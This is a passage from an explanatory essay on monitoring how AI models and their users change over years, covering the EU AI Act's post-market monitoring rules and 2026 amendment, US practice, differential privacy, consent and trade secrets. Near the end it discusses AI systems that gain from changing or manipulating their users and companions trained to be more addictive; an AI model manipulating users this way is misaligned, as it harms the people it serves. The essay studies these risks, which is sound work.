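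Open-weight models avoid the problem of retirement, but researchers can't use them as a substitute for the old version of a commercial product that people have used for two years. Ordinary use of open-weight models is also harder to observe, because people can run them on their own computers or through many different companies, and nobody holds all the logs. Rao and colleagues list the later effects of open-weight models among those that are hard to monitor.

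Researchers also need to know when a model changes. OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates doesn't bind other companies, such as the one that upgraded Tessa.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on monitoring after release, but they apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems with certain listed uses, such as biometric identification, and safety components in regulated products. Article 72 requires their providers to collect, document and analyse data throughout each system's lifetime, according to Standard Intelligence's compliance guide *Post-market monitoring*.

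Collecting data throughout a system's lifetime could reveal gradual change, but the duty has a narrower purpose. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers monitor a system to find out whether they need to act immediately to correct or prevent a problem. A provider could probably comply by reviewing complaints and checking that error rates stay acceptable. The definition doesn't mention repeating the same tests, keeping an old version for comparison or asking whether users' preferences have changed.

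A compulsory template could have specified such measurements. The original Article 72, in Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt one by 2 February 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced the compulsory template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated benefit is that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisations, but they will probably collect data in ways that make it hard for researchers to compare.

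The amendment also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It did not expressly postpone the monitoring duty, which is in another chapter, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats monitoring as compulsory since 2 August 2026 for some product-related systems. That reading is doubtful because the amendment also delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

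Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect have a further exemption. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A system that stays the same while its users change could therefore remain exempt for years. This may also be true of a system whose answers shift as its memory fills, because its design does not change.

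Most everyday assistants are probably not high-risk systems, so the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models matter more for them. Providers of the most powerful models have to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The 2026 amendment did not change these duties, but it gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office can demand information and inspect companies, so it could obtain a complete history of updates, but these provisions give researchers no equivalent power.

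Reports of serious incidents are a poor way to detect slow change. The Act counts an event as serious if it leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A user who gradually comes to rely on an assistant for moral judgments would not normally appear in such a report. Rao and colleagues quote a researcher who asks how incident reports can capture harm that is spread across thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them.

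### Monitoring in the United States

The report by Rao and colleagues discusses long-term change more directly than the AI Act does, but it imposes no duties. It draws on three workshops in 2025 and 87 publications. Workshop participants asked how to detect when a model becomes out of date and how to record the ways using AI changes people's behaviour. The report's list of unsolved problems includes drift, the extra work of long-term tracking and the lack of research on feedback between people and AI. It also finds that companies lack trusted standards for monitoring and have not settled how often to monitor.

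Rao and colleagues mention that US federal agencies are required to continuously monitor the AI they use. An agency that checks its own systems could produce useful records of how their behaviour changes, but researchers could learn little from these records about the values of people who use a commercial assistant at home.

### Privacy over several years

A long conversation history is much harder to anonymise than a single conversation. Suppose a history reveals nine independent facts about someone, each true of one person in ten. All nine are true of only about one person in a billion, so together they would single out nearly anyone in Germany. A year of conversations could easily reveal more than nine facts, and may also include details about friends or partners who never agreed to take part.

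Removing names isn't enough, because those facts remain. *RealCompanion* (2026), a dataset of companion-app conversations covering 36 to 120 days per person, goes further by rewording every message while keeping its meaning, and by shifting all the dates by a different amount for each person. Outside researchers can't measure how much the rewording affected results, because they don't have the original text. They also can't tell which conversations took place before a particular update or election. The date shifts protect people well but make the data nearly useless for comparing model versions, unless the dataset also labels each message with the version that wrote it.

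A company can also keep the conversations in-house and publish only averages. Differential privacy adds random noise to published figures, so nobody can tell with much confidence whether a given person's data are included. On a 100-point scale, one person can move the average of 1,000 people by at most 0.1 points. At a common privacy setting (ε = 1), noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14 points is enough. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20, ordinary sampling error is about 0.6 points, so the noise adds little to the total error.

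Differential privacy requires more noise in a long study. With the simplest method, publishing seven waves under the same overall guarantee takes seven times as much noise in each wave, or about 1 point. That is a large error when the effect to be detected is 0.1 standard deviations, or 2 points. For a group of 20 people, the noise would be about 50 points. Differential privacy therefore suits large groups, but the noise would obscure what happened to small groups of vulnerable users.

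Researchers could also score conversations on participants' devices and collect only the scores. But if the AI grader later turned out to be faulty, they couldn't grade the conversations again. Grading all the waves together, as recommended earlier, requires keeping the text until the end of the study. Deleting it sooner would protect participants better but make the results less reliable.

### Consent that has to last

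People who agree to take part in a long study can't know what they will tell an assistant two years later. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, participants clicked "I Agree" once, before they exported their histories. The form explained the risk of a breach, gave them the right to withdraw at any time, and said that researchers might later reuse the data without identifying details. Consenting once is reasonable for past conversations, since participants can look through them before deciding, but future conversations may concern an illness or a divorce that nobody expected.

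Researchers studying value change have a particular reason to ask again, because they assume that people's values may change. Someone who cared little about privacy at the start may care a great deal by the 12-month wave.

But asking participants for consent again loses some of them. The study described earlier needed 1,569 people per group at the start to allow for 40% dropping out. If a further 5% refused at each of the six later waves, it would need about 2,134 per group, compared with about 1,651 if researchers asked only once, after a year. Those who refuse may also be the ones with the most private conversations, in which case larger groups would not remove the bias. A yearly request, with a simple way to withdraw or exclude a conversation at any time, seems a fair compromise.

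### Trade secrets and the risk of manipulation

Companies have commercial reasons to withhold data. Rao and colleagues cite trade secrets, legal risk and the lack of reward for openness. Privacy promises to business customers can also prevent companies from sharing logs.

Researchers can study an update's effects without knowing everything about the update. A developer could attach a version code to each reply and change it whenever the weights, system prompt, memory or tools changed. Researchers would then know when something had changed, but not what. Competitors could count the changes, but this seems a small loss compared with publishing the system prompt. Researchers couldn't tell from the code why an update affected people, so some studies would still need confidential access to the details.

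Companies could also let independent researchers analyze logs on the companies' own systems. This protects secrets and privacy better than releasing the data, but it lets the company decide who gets access and which questions they may ask. One participant in the workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal checks when so many have failed. An agreement letting researchers publish whatever they find on questions registered in advance would reduce this problem, though a company could refuse to sign it.

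A more troubling objection is that data on how people change could help others change them. A dataset that shows which replies made lonely people more attached over six months could be used to study harm or to train a more addictive companion, and the two uses can be hard to separate. *ShareChat* describes long conversations as valuable for training models on how users' goals develop, and *RealCompanion* tests how well models understand a person from months of messages. The theorem of Carroll and colleagues suggests that a system that learns over longer periods can have more to gain from changing its users.

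Withholding data from researchers would do little to stop the largest developers from learning how to manipulate users, because they already have the logs and can test different versions on their users. It would do more to hinder smaller companies, political campaigns or governments that lack such data. There is therefore a good case for publishing average effects, which the public needs to judge these products, while keeping individual histories under controlled access and forbidding their use for training. But even averages can help a manipulator choose a method, and a ban on training is hard to enforce once somebody has copied the data.
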